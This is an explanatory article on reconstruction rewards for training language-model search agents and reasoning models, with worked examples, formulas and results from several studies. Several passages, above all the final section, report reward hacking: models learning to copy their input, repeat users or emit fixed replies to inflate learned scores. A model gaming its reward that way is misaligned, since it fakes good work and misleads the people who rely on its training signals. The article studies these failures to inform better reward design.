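# Reconstruction rewards for language-model agents, and how copied words leak the input

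## What a reconstruction reward is and why search agents are trained with one

A reconstruction reward is a training score for the output of an AI model. A second model, the reconstructor, reads the output and tries to recover the input that led to it. The closer the recovered input is to the original, the higher the score. The reward doesn't require correct answers, so it suits tasks where they are expensive or do not exist. Researchers in machine translation trained models this way from 2016. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (An, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language models that search for information, and its models reached average scores close to those of models trained with correct answers.

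### A search agent at work

A search agent is a language model that can query a search engine while it works on a question. It writes a query, reads the results, writes another query in light of them, and eventually answers. Suppose a user asks for the population of the city where the architect of the Burj Khalifa was born. Few web pages answer that in one place, so the agent has to go step by step. An and colleagues illustrate their method with a run of this kind:

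| Step | What the agent writes | What the search engine returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who is the architect of the Burj Khalifa? | Adrian Smith |
| 2 | Where was Adrian Smith born? | Chicago |
| 3 | What is the population of Chicago? | About 2.7 million |
| 4 | Final response: Adrian Smith, architect of the Burj Khalifa, was born in Chicago, a city of about 2.7 million people | |

Each query is an action, and the search results it returns are an observation. The full record of the run, including the final response, is a trajectory. The run above is $\tau = (a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, a_3, o_3, a_4)$, where the final response counts as the last action and has no observation after it. The name in the second query is not in the user's question; the agent took it from the first observation. It also could not have written the third query without running the second. Researchers call questions that need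 a chain of searches like this "multi-hop".

The same question can produce worse runs. An and colleagues describe one in which the agent stops after two searches and reports only that Smith came from Chicago. In another, the agent looks up the tower's chief structural engineer, William F. Baker, and ends with the population of Fulton, Missouri, about 12,000. Each search in the Baker run follows sensibly from the one before, but the agent ends up answering a question the user did not ask.

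A trajectory is one long text, written partly by the model and partly by the software around it. In *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its query between a pair of markers. When the closing marker appears, the software sends the query to the search engine and pastes the results into the text, and the model continues writing. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions.

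### Training by trial and score

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a reward function gives each attempt a numerical score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. The model gets no example trajectories to imitate, so the reward function alone defines good work. Any behaviour that raises the reward tends to become more frequent, whether or not the designers intended it.

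Jin and colleagues trained a search agent with gold supervision, which means training with known correct answers. The agent received credit only when its answer exactly matched the stored correct answer. The reward did not depend on how the agent searched, but it was enough for the agent to learn to search. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 41% higher, in relative terms, than baselines that retrieved documents without this training. Jin and colleagues left the search engine's text out of the parameter update because the model had not written it.

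Many current systems, including Cycle-Consistent Search, turn rewards into updates with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 and, as *OR Else* (2026) recounts, later used group-relative training at larger scale for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Older methods train an additional model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one. For each question it samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores them all and compares each with the rest of the group:

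$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $\bar{r}$ and $s_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's $G$ rewards, $A_i$ is the output's group-relative advantage, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs that scored above their group's mean (positive advantage) more probable and those that scored below it (negative advantage) less probable. Every word the model wrote in a trajectory gets the same advantage, so even a sensible query becomes less probable if it was part of a failed trajectory.

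If two of five trajectories for the Burj Khalifa question end in the correct answer, the rewards are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of about 0.49. Each success gets an advantage of about 1.22 and each failure about −0.82. If all five succeed or all five fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare outcomes larger advantages. If only one trajectory in five succeeds instead of two, its advantage rises from 1.22 to 2. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The division also magnifies small differences when a reward can take any value between 0 and 1, as a reconstruction reward can. Rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.88, 0.88 and 0.88 produce practically the same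 advantages as 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a gap of 0.02 can affect an update as strongly as a gap of 1, whatever caused it.

### The cost of correct answers

Gold supervision works where somebody has already written down the answers. According to Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, mathematics requires expert-annotated solutions, and programming requires thorough test suites and somewhere to run them. An and colleagues add that in specialised or fast-changing fields the answers are often too expensive to collect, or unavailable. In the running example, Chicago's population changes every year, so a correct response may be marked wrong against an answer recorded some years ago. Exact matching would also reject "2,700,000" if the stored answer were "2.7 million". A request for a long research report has no single string to match.

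Several methods train without such labels:

- Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), from Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, samples many answers to a question, takes the most common one as correct, and gives a reward of 1 to every answer that agrees with it and 0 to the others.
- Reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF), from Zhao and colleagues, rewards the model's own confidence, which they measure by how far its predictions for each next word depart from an even spread over the whole vocabulary.
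- A judge model can score each trajectory against a written rubric; the rubric that An and colleagues wrote for comparison covers the quality of the response, the progress of the searches and the use of the evidence.

The first two have worked well in mathematics. Zuo and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American competition for school students, using the problems without their answers. Zhao and colleagues trained a smaller model on confidence alone, and it scored 61.2% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 63.6% for the same model trained with correct answers.

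Agreement and confidence are still only proxies for correctness. When the most common answer is wrong, TTRL rewards it, and its share of the votes grows from round to round, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Drawing more samples does not fix this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between the error caused by drawing too few samples and the error that remains when the model's most likely answer is wrong. It concludes that the second kind generally cannot be identified without outside supervision.

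An and colleagues object to all three for a different reason, specific to search. An agent could answer from memory, confidently and the same way every time, and get full reward under TTRL or RLIF without finding anything. A rubric can at least cover the evidence, but then the reward depends on the judge's opinion of it. They wanted a reward that depends on whether the agent gathered the information the question required.

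### From question to trajectory and back

Their proposal rests on a hypothesis about good searches: a good trajectory holds everything a reader needs to work out which question prompted it. Training then runs a loop,

$$q \rightarrow \tau \rightarrow \hat{q}$$

in which $q$ is the user's question, $\tau$ the agent's trajectory and $\hat{q}$ the question that the reconstructor recovers from it. The reward is the similarity in meaning between $q$ and $\hat{q}$.

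Someone who saw the complete run's three searches and results from the table, but not the user's question, could state the question with some confidence, because the searches go from a building to its architect, then to the architect's birthplace, then to that place's population. From the run that stopped early, they would probably guess that the user wanted to know where the architect came from. From the Baker run, they would guess that the question was about a structural engineer. Only the first guess matches what the user asked, so the complete run should earn the highest reward of the three. Ranking the runs this way doesn't require anyone to look up Chicago's population.

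An and colleagues also put the aim in terms of information theory. Write $H(Q)$ for the uncertainty about which question the user asked before anyone reads the trajectory, and $H(Q \mid \mathcal{T})$ for the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The difference is the mutual information between question and trajectory:

$$I(Q; \mathcal{T}) = H(Q) - H(Q \mid \mathcal{T})$$

The entropy $H(Q)$ depends only on what users ask, so the agent can raise the mutual information only by producing trajectories that leave less doubt about the question. This means raising the average of $\log P(q \mid \tau)$, the log-probability of the original question given the trajectory. Nobody can compute that probability exactly, so the reconstructor is used to estimate it.

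### Cycle consistency before search agents

Cycle consistency is the requirement that a mapping followed by its reverse should return roughly the original input. Human translators have long used it to check their work by translating a text back into its original language and comparing the two versions.

*Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2016) turned reconstruction into a reward. One model translates an English sentence into French, and a second translates the French back. The reward for the French sentence has two parts: the log-probability that the second model assigns to the original English, and a language model's score for how natural the French is. The naturalness score is included because a sentence can be easy to translate back without being good French, but its weight in the experiments was only 0.005, so nearly all the weight was on reconstruction.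 Both translators were first trained on sentence pairs in the ordinary way, then improved using text in one language at a time. With a tenth of the 12 million available pairs, the French-to-English model scored 27.50 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human reference translations. This was about the same as the 27.49 scored by a standard system trained on all the pairs.

The phrase "cycle consistent" became familiar through work on images. Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017), in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, trained a network to turn photographs of horses into zebras without any matched pairs of pictures. A network trained only to produce convincing zebras could turn any horse into any zebra, so they trained a second network to turn the zebras back into horses and penalised the pixel-by-pixel difference between the original picture and the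 reconstructed one.

Late in 2017, two groups trained translation systems without sentence pairs, using only separate collections of text in each language: Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, and Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*. Lample's group began with a crude word-by-word translator, trained a model to recover each original sentence from its poor translation, used the improved model to make better translations, and repeated the process. They also trained the model to restore sentences within one language, but had to drop and shuffle words in the input because the model otherwise quickly learned to copy it. Their system reached 15.1 BLEU on a standard English-French test. About five months later, Lample, Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised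 Machine Translation*, reported 28.1 on an English-French benchmark, also without sentence pairs. These systems used recovery as an ordinary training loss, not a reward, so the 2016 work is closer to what came later.

The loop then spread to other language tasks. For example, *Dual Learning for Semi-Supervised Natural Language Understanding* (Zhu, Cao and Yu, 2020) ran it between a user's request, such as one for a flight, and a structured record of what the user wants. In 2026, Cycle-Consistent Search applied it to agent trajectories. A search agent writes its queries and final response in the same language as the question, so the intermediate text can repeat many of the question's words, while a French translation shares few words with its English original.

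Those queries and responses often repeat the question's words, so a reconstructor can recover the question from those words even when the searches found nothing useful. The reward can then go up without the search improving.

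## Deciding which part of the input must be recovered

A reconstructor can try to recover the whole input or one part of it, and the choice determines what kind of work the reward measures. An and colleagues chose to recover the whole question, while researchers working on mathematics usually hide one number in a problem and ask for only that number. The same piece of information theory justifies both choices.

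### From mutual information to a reward

Suppose a user asks one of eight equally likely questions. Identifying the question takes three yes-or-no answers, so the uncertainty $H(Q)$ is $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. A search agent produces a trajectory that rules out six questions and leaves the other two equally likely. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the trajectory carries $3 - 1 = 2$ bits of information about the question. In this example, a trajectory can carry from 0 bits, if it fits all eight questions equally well, to 3 bits, if it fits only one.

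Training cannot change the 3 bits, only the remaining uncertainty $H(Q \mid \mathcal{T})$. That is by definition the average of $-\log P(q \mid \tau)$, so the mutual information is

$$I(Q; \mathcal{T}) = H(Q) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(q \mid \tau)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over questions and trajectories. In the example $P(q \mid \tau)$ is 1/2, its base-2 logarithm is −1, and the sum is again 2 bits.

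$P(q \mid \tau)$ is the probability that an ideal reader would give to the question after reading the trajectory. Working it out would mean knowing how likely the agent was to produce that exact trajectory for every question a user might have asked. An and colleagues use a fixed reconstructor instead, which has its own probabilities $P_\phi(q \mid \tau)$. Multiplying and dividing by $P_\phi$ inside the logarithm gives the cost of the substitution:

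$$I(Q; \mathcal{T}) = H(Q) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\phi(q \mid \tau)\right] + \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid \tau) \,\|\, P_\phi(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)\right]$$

The last term is an average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. Dropping it leaves a lower bound on the mutual information:

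$$I(Q; \mathcal{T}) \geq H(Q) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log P_\phi(q \mid \tau)\right]$$

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) attributes this bound to Barber and Agakov (2003). *Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) gives the gap between the bound and the true mutual information as the same expected KL divergence.

Suppose a mediocre reconstructor reads the trajectory from the example and spreads its probability evenly over four questions, including the two that are still possible. The true question gets probability 1/4, whose base-2 logarithm is −2, so the bound is $3 - 2 = 1$ bit. The trajectory still carries 2 bits, and the 1-bit gap is the KL divergence. A worse reconstructor might give each of the two possible questions only 1/16. The bound would then be −1 bit, which is useless because mutual information is never negative.

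With a fixed reconstructor, the agent maximises the information in its trajectories minus this gap. It can do so by finding out more of what the question requires, or by writing trajectories that this particular reconstructor decodes more accurately. If a change of wording raises the reconstructor's probability for the true question from 1/4 to 1/2, the agent gains a full bit of reward, even though an ideal reader would learn nothing more. Mutual information also does not depend on where the information came from, so a trajectory that copies the question gets all 3 bits.

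In Cycle-Consistent Search, An and colleagues have the reconstructor write out one question and base the reward on its similarity to the original. On the example trajectory, even an ideal reconstructor would write the wrong question half the time. The lower bound motivates this reward but doesn't strictly apply to it. The 2016 translation work was closer to the formula because it used the log-probability itself.

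### When the whole input is the wrong target

*DuPO* (She, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes two obstacles to recovering a whole input. Its example of the first is a problem that asks for the total number of balls in a box with 3 red and 5 blue ones. The correct answer is 8, but 8 also answers "What is 10 − 2?" and a question about the atomic number of oxygen, so nobody could recover the original problem from it. A correct answer and a wrong one would both fail the test and receive the same reward.

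AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so an answer can carry at most about 10 bits of information about the problem. That is too little to recover a problem that takes several lines to state, even with a better reconstructor.

The other obstacle is a reconstructor that is weaker than the model it scores. She and colleagues give the example of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" and a correct German translation, in which "quick" becomes "schnelle". If the reverse translator turns "schnelle" into "fast", the recovered sentence differs from the original and the correct translation loses reward. The translation does carry the information, but it loses reward because the reconstructor produces a different word and the similarity measure treats "fast" and "quick" as different.

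A model's accuracy can change a lot when a problem is reversed. In *ReverseMath*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) took problems from six mathematics benchmarks, hid a number in each, supplied the original answer and asked for the hidden number. They tested 20 open models on the original and reversed versions. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B's accuracy fell from 71.3% to 43.8% on AgentCoMa, a benchmark that mixes arithmetic with common sense. Gemma3-27B's rose from 16.4% to 43.6% on the 2025 AIME problems, though the benchmark is small and the model started from a low score. Reversed problems are therefore not always harder, but a designer can't assume that a model that solves a problem can also solve it backwards. Models from the same family also tended to fail on the same reversed problems, so a reconstructor from the agent's own family may not be much of an extra check.

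### Hiding one number

For maths problems, the usual remedy is to give the reconstructor most of the problem and ask for the rest. Researchers first used this to choose between answers, without any training. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (2022) masks a condition in an arithmetic problem, adds a candidate answer as a new condition, and favours the candidate that lets a model recover the masked condition most consistently.

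Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Forward-Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models for Mathematical Verification*, give an example in which this beats a majority vote. The problem is to find the smallest of three consecutive odd numbers that add up to 69. The model answered 23 in 24 of 40 attempts and gave the correct answer, 21, in the other 16. They then replaced 69 with $x$ and asked the model to find $x$ from each candidate. All ten attempts that started from 21 returned 69, while all ten that started from 23 returned 75, the sum of 23, 25 and 27.

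The check was much noisier on average. Across six datasets, models recovered the hidden number about twice as often from correct answers as from wrong ones. At that ratio, if half of a model's answers are correct, a successful recovery raises the chance that an answer is correct from 1/2 to only 2/3. Some numbers also play no part in the solution, so a model can't recover them from any answer.

DuPO turned the check into a training reward. She and colleagues split the input $x$ into a known part $x_k$ and an unknown part $x_u$. The model sees the whole input and produces an output $y$. The reconstructor, which can be the same model, sees $y$ and $x_k$ and produces a guess $\hat{x}_u$. The reward is

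$$r(x, y) \propto \exp\left(-\lambda \, d(x_u, \hat{x}_u)\right)$$

where $d$ is a distance suited to the task and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the reward falls as the distance grows. In mathematics the guess is either equal to the hidden number or not, and the reward is binary.

Their simplest case is the sum $A + B$, with $A$ known and $B$ hidden. Let $A$ be 3 and $B$ be 5. If the model outputs 8, the reconstructor computes $8 - 3 = 5$ and the output earns the reward. If the model outputs 9, the reconstructor gets 6 and the output earns no reward. Many pairs of numbers add up to 8, but only $B = 5$ fits once the reconstructor is given $A = 3$.

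The information-theoretic argument carries over with everything conditioned on the known part. The output should now be informative about $x_u$ to a reader who already has $x_k$:

$$I(X_u; Y \mid X_k) = H(X_u \mid X_k) - H(X_u \mid Y, X_k)$$

If $B$ could have been any of eight equally likely values, the correct sum supplies all 3 bits about it.

A more realistically difficult example is a competition problem that gives a triangle's circumradius as 13 and its inradius as 6, adds a condition on the position of the two circles' centres, and asks for the product of two sides. The correct answer is 468. She and her colleagues hid one of the two radii and gave the model three candidate answers. The model recovered the hidden radius in 69.1% of attempts from 468, and never from 108 or 312. For triangles of this kind, the product of the two sides is six times the product of the radii, so an answer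 of 312 with an inradius of 6 implies a circumradius of 8⅔ instead of 13.

### Choosing which number to hide

She and colleagues choose the numbers automatically. A program finds the numbers in a problem and skips those in subscripts, inequality constraints, common exponential bases and function arguments. It replaces each remaining number with a randomly named variable and adds a request to find that variable given the answer. One problem can produce several reverse questions this way. A model then generates a pool of answers to the original problem and tries each reverse question with each answer. A reverse question has to pass two rules:

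- Answerability: at least one answer in the pool must lead to the hidden number.
- Uniqueness: at most one answer in the pool may lead to it.

Answerability removes numbers that the answer doesn't determine. If a problem asks how many 8-seat vans 30 people need, the answer is 4, but 4 vans would also be right for 25 people or 32, so a model is unlikely to recover the 30. Uniqueness removes numbers that the reconstructor can find without the answer. If a problem asks for the area of a right-angled triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, and the program hides the 5, the reconstructor can work it out from the 3 and the 4, so every candidate area would earn the reward.

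Neither rule uses a stored correct answer. They make sure that one answer in the pool stands out, but not that it is right. A model that misreads a problem the same way in both directions can recover the hidden number from a wrong answer.

The selection takes a lot of computation. She and colleagues started with about 1.8 million prompts from public datasets, reduced them to 318,649 distinct problems, and produced 1,059,671 reverse questions from those. They used one model to generate 32 candidate answers for each problem, more than 10 million in all, and tested the reverse questions against them. They then repeated the process with a second model and 8 candidates per problem. In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, they listed the amount of computation as a limitation.

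### What DuPO achieved in mathematics

She and her colleagues trained four models that were already strong at reasoning for their size and tested them on four sets of competition problems: AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT. Average scores rose by 6.4 points across the four models.

| Model | Average before (%) | Average after DuPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 30.2 | 36.5 |
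| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.6 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 67.9 | 74.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 77.1 | 84.4 |

These test sets are small. The largest gain was Nemotron's on AIME 2025, from 73.3% to 90.0%, or five more problems out of 30. On AIME 2024 the same model stayed at 83.3%.

A comparison with training on correct answers is more informative about the reward itself. She and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3-4B, which had no later training for reasoning, once with DuPO's reward and once with correct answers on the same problems. The two runs stayed close throughout, and both reached about 35% average accuracy by step 600. On this data, recovering a well-chosen number was about as good a training signal as the correct answer.

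Much of the gain depends on the choice of number. When She and colleagues dropped the two selection rules, the average over three of the test sets fell by 3.6 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, about half of its gain, and by 5.4 points for Qwen3-4B, most of its gain. The 5.4-point figure may be slightly too high, because the chart for this experiment gives Qwen3-4B 73.3% on AIME 2025 after full DuPO training, while the main results give 70.0%.

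The reward can also be used to choose answers without any training. For each test problem, a model generates several solutions, answers the reverse questions eight times from each solution's final answer, and submits the solution whose answer let it recover the hidden numbers most often. This raised Qwen3-4B's average over the two AIME sets from 68.4% to 77.7%, with a gain of 16.6 points on the 2024 problems but only 2.2 on the 2025 problems. The 1.5-billion-parameter model also improved more on the 2024 set, where it rose from 20.0% to 53.3%, than on the 2025 set, where it reached only 24.1%.

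### Translation, where the whole sentence comes back

For translation, DuPO rewards recovery of the whole sentence. The reverse model translates the output back, and the result is compared with the original using BLEU, which measures word overlap. Training with this reward raised the score of Seed-X-7B-Instruct, a translation model from ByteDance, from 87.0 to 89.1 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. The much larger DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2. The test covered all 756 directions among 28 languages, with 50 sentences for each. Because the model wasn't trained on COMET, the improvement isn't just a better fit to the BLEU reward. Human judges gave the trained model an average of 3.67 out of 4, against 3.66 for GPT-4o and 3.44 for Google Translate, but they did not score the model as it was before training.

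The problem with "fast" and "quick" remains in this half of the work. The paper gives two Chinese translations of an English sentence about the West losing its knowledge of Greek. Translated back into English, the first matches the original almost word for word and scores 82.07. The second has "understanding of the Greek language" for "knowledge of Greek" and "fades" for "declined", and scores 16.11. She et al. describe the second as semantic drift, but its meaning is nearly the same, and most of the 66-point difference comes from word choice.

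### Whether an answer can give away the hidden number

A worked solution to the triangle problem would probably mention the circumradius of 13 in its first few lines. A reconstructor that read the solution could copy the 13, so a solution with the wrong final answer would still earn full reward. DuPO avoids this by putting only the final answer into the reverse question. The DuPO paper does not present this as a defence against leakage or discuss what happens if an answer restates the hidden value.

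The protection therefore depends on the limits on what counts as an answer. "13 × 36" correctly expresses 468 but contains the hidden number. "13 × 30" is wrong, but a reconstructor might still pick out the 13. If the training software accepted unsimplified expressions, a model could learn to answer that way. The uniqueness rule would not catch this, because She and colleagues applied it to answers generated before training began. Accepting only a single simplified number would prevent most of this leakage.

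Zhao and colleagues built a leakage check into ReverseMath. A verifier model reads each reversed problem and either solves it, reports that the problem has no unique answer, or reports that the text reveals the masked value or makes it trivial to find. The program keeps a problem only if the verifier's solution matches the masked number. This check covers the wording of the problem, and a reconstruction reward would need a similar check on the model's output.

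One result in *DuPO* gives reason to check for some kind of leakage. At the start of training, the base version of Qwen3-4B answered 15.2% of the original problems correctly but 52.6% of the reverse questions. *DuPO* attributes the high starting figure to selecting reverse questions of suitable difficulty. If those questions contained the model's own answers, as they do when the reward is computed, then at least 37% of its attempts recovered the hidden number from a wrong answer. The figure would not suggest leakage if it covered only reverse questions that contained correct answers.

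### Full or partial recovery for a search agent

Partial recovery looks attractive for search too, since a name is easier to check than a whole question. The three Burj Khalifa runs show the difficulty: the complete one, the short one that stopped at the architect's birthplace, and the Baker run. Suppose the reconstructor sees the question with one part blanked out:

| Hidden part | Complete run | Short run | Baker run |
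|---|---|---|---|
| "Burj Khalifa" | recovered | recovered | recovered |
| "architect" | recovered | recovered | not recovered |
| "population" | recovered | not recovered | recovered |

No single blank distinguishes the complete run from both of the other runs. Each part of a multi-hop question corresponds to a different piece of the work, so recovering the whole question tests all the pieces together. A designer could instead blank out each part in turn and average the results, but this requires several reconstructions per trajectory.

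The visible part of the question also gives hints about the hidden part. A reader who sees "the city where the ___ of the Burj Khalifa was born" may well guess "architect" without looking at the trajectory, so $H(X_u \mid X_k)$ is small and the agent's searches can add little information. Numbers in mathematics problems are usually harder to guess, and a program can check them exactly. Jiang and colleagues tried hiding words in two tasks outside mathematics and got small improvements, but noted that the informative words are harder to find in more complicated questions. For creative writing, She and colleagues suggest hiding the theme, style or tone that the user asked for, but they have not tested this.

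The length of the output also matters. A final answer in mathematics is much shorter than the problem, so it can be used to recover at most one number from the problem. A search trajectory is much longer than the question and normally contains enough information to recover the whole question, but it also leaves far more room for copied words than a final answer does.

### Predicting what the output will be needed for

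A third possibility is to recover nothing from the input and to predict something the output should be useful for. Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026), in *MaxIM*, did this for models that keep a running summary of a long text. The model reads a scientific paper 500 tokens (word fragments) at a time and updates a summary of at most 500 tokens. Another model, the critic, then measures how much the summary $z$ helps to predict a target $Y$, such as the answers to questions about the paper that come at the end:

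$$r_{\text{pred}} = \log q_\phi(Y \mid z) - \log q_\phi(Y \mid \text{no summary})$$

They divide this by the length of the target. The subtraction corrects for targets that are easy to predict without any summary. A search agent trained with GRPO on the log-probability of the question would not need the subtraction, because every trajectory in a group answers the same question, so the subtracted term would cancel.

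If the reward measures only prediction, a model can raise it by inventing plausible text that fits the target. Jeong and colleagues therefore added a second reward, which compares how probable the summary is with and without the previous summary and the new passage as context. They considered using reconstruction instead, which means recovering the earlier text from the summary, but rejected it because a summary can contain every true statement needed for the recovery and also include false ones without necessarily making the recovery worse. The same objection applies to a search agent's final response.

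On 338 test papers, with points deducted for wrong guesses, the full method scored 66.4%. A model trained only on the final task reward scored 54.4%, and one trained without the second reward scored 51.5%. In a separate experiment on conversations, the second reward reduced the share of false or distorted claims in the summaries from 6.5% to 4.3%. It did not reduce such claims on the scientific papers, where the share was 1.1% with the reward and 0.6% without it.

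The method needs targets during training, which Jeong and colleagues generated with a language model. For a search agent, the natural target would be the correct answer to the user's question, but An and colleagues designed their reward for cases where the correct answer isn't known.

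## How copying the input earns a high reward

If the reconstructor reads the whole trajectory, an agent can earn the highest possible reward by writing the user's question into one of its queries, however poor its search is. An and colleagues call this a degenerate solution. By 2019, a chatbot trained on this kind of reward had already learned to repeat whatever people wrote to it.

### Why a copy gets the maximum

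Suppose an agent always uses the question, word for word, as its first query. Anyone who knows this can identify the question from the trajectory with certainty, so $H(Q \mid \mathcal{T})$ is zero and the mutual information equals $H(Q)$. No trajectory can score higher, because uncertainty can't be negative. The search results and later queries don't affect this calculation, so an agent that copies the question and then searches well gets the same reward as one that copies it and stops.

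Good searches that don't copy the question will often score lower, because several questions can lead to the same searches. For example, an agent would also need the three searches in the complete Burj Khalifa run to find out whether the architect was born in a city of more than two million people. A reader of the run has to divide their probability between that question and the original one, unless the run contains a copy of the original.

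The search results also contribute less to the mutual information than one might expect. Write $h_{t-1}$ for everything in the trajectory before step $t$. The chain rule for mutual information splits the total into a part for each query and a part for each set of results:

$$I(Q; \mathcal{T}) = \sum_t \Big[ I(Q; a_t \mid h_{t-1}) + I(Q; o_t \mid h_{t-1}, a_t) \Big]$$

The search engine receives only the query, so its results depend on the user's question only through that query. An ideal reader who already has the query therefore learns nothing more about the question from the results, and the second term is zero at every step. All the information about the question comes from text that the agent wrote.

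A real reconstructor can't run the searches and has limited knowledge, so the search results do help it. For example, the first result in the complete run explains why the agent later asked about Adrian Smith. But when a query contains the whole question, the reconstructor doesn't need this help.

### A chatbot that repeated its users

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *DIALOGPT*, trained a chatbot at Microsoft on 147 million exchanges from Reddit. Chatbots of the time often gave bland replies such as "I don't know", which fit almost any message. To discourage them, the researchers used a second model that read a reply and estimated the probability of the message that had prompted it. A bland reply could follow many different messages, so the second model gives each of them a low probability. This is the same kind of score as $P_\phi(q \mid \tau)$, with a message in place of the question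 and a reply in place of the trajectory.

Zhang and colleagues then tried the score as a reward for reinforcement learning. The reward on held-out conversations rose steadily, but the model ended up repeating the message it had received. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought training was going well. Repeating the message earns about as high a reward as any solution can, although they describe it as a local optimum, meaning a solution that is better than its neighbours but not necessarily the best.

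They had not seen this in earlier work with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Their hypothesis was that transformers, the design behind current language models, can get stuck in such solutions because they are more powerful. But the earlier systems also had different rewards:

- Zhang, Galley and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Informative and Diverse Conversational Responses via Adversarial Information Maximization*, gave the reconstruction score a weight of only 0.1. They combined it with a loss that pushed replies to resemble human ones and a small amount of ordinary training on real replies.
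- Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, added the log-probability of the reply given the message to the log-probability of the message given the reply. A copied message does well on the reconstruction part but usually badly on the other, because people seldom answer by repeating what they have just heard.

The DialoGPT reward had only the reconstruction part, so the switch to transformers may not fully explain the copying. The architecture could still have contributed, because the 2018 network compressed each message into 100 numbers before replying, which makes it hard to copy a long message word for word.

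The same score worked well for choosing between replies. Zhang, Sun and their colleagues generated 16 replies to each message with DialoGPT, then chose the one from which the second model could most easily predict the message. The share of distinct two-word sequences, a measure of variety, rose from 26.3% to 45.6%. METEOR, which measures overlap with human replies, rose from 9.8% to 11.2%, although BLEU fell from 4.6% to 3.9%. Human judges sometimes preferred the chosen replies to replies written by people.

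Picking one of 16 replies is safer than training because it doesn't change the model. It can make a rare kind of reply at most 16 times as common. If the chatbot repeats the message once in 10,000 replies, users will see a repetition at most about once in 625. Training has no such limit, since each rewarded copy makes further copies more likely.

### Copying under other learned scores

In *Probing the Robustness of Trained Metrics for Conversational Dialogue Systems*, Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2022) deliberately looked for this kind of failure. They used each of six learned metrics, which are models that rate a reply given the conversation so far, as a reward for training the chatbot Blenderbot on each of three datasets. They repeated each of these 18 experiments ten times, then examined the run with the highest reward.

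In 13 of the 18 combinations, the chatbot ended up giving the same reply to everything. In three, it copied parts of the conversation, sometimes with small changes such as replacing "you" with "I". In the other two, it used a fixed template filled in with a few words from the conversation.

Unlike these metrics, which do not measure reconstruction, a reconstruction reward would score the fixed replies poorly, because a reply that never changes carries no information about the message. It would still score copying very well, so it would remove fixed replies, the most common failure in this study, but encourage copying.

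Deriu and colleagues also scored plain copies of the conversation without any training. On DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations, five of the six metrics rated the copies above human replies:

| Metric | Human replies | Copied conversation |
|---|---|---|
| USR Ret | 0.928 | 0.998 |
| USR MLM | 0.409 | 0.811 |
| USR Full | 7.904 | 9.429 |
| MAUDE | 0.898 | 0.921 |
| BlenderLM | 0.183 | 0.233 |
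| ATT | 0.0006 | 0.0002 |

Across the three datasets, copies of the input scored higher than human replies in 12 of the 18 combinations. ATT was the only metric on which copies always scored lower, but the chatbot raised its ATT score from near zero to between 0.4 and 0.8 by producing fixed strings of near-gibberish.

Training did not always lead to copying, even where copying would have earned a higher reward. With USR Full on DailyDialog, the chatbot settled on a template and scored 7.091, below the score for human replies and well below the 9.429 it could have scored by copying.

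The same problem has appeared more recently in language models trained to translate. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model on a learned score that compares the original sentence with its translation. The score rates meaning but doesn't check the language, so an output that repeats the original gets the maximum score. After the model was trained on this score alone, the share of its outputs in the wrong language rose from 7.67% to 92.43%. Those outputs also include translations into a third language, so the share of copies is unknown. In *Translation with Thought* (2026), a model trained only on a score for meaning similarly wrote vague paraphrases or copied words from the original.

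*Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (Attia and Fikri, 2026) tested an actual reconstruction reward, which neither of these scores is, with better results. A model translated English sentences into another language and back, and was rewarded for recovering the English. Overlap with human reference translations rose in all six languages tested, for both model sizes. In Dyula, a West African language, the smaller model's score rose from 18.03 to 22.50 out of 100. A model that had learned to leave sentences in English would have scored much lower on this test.

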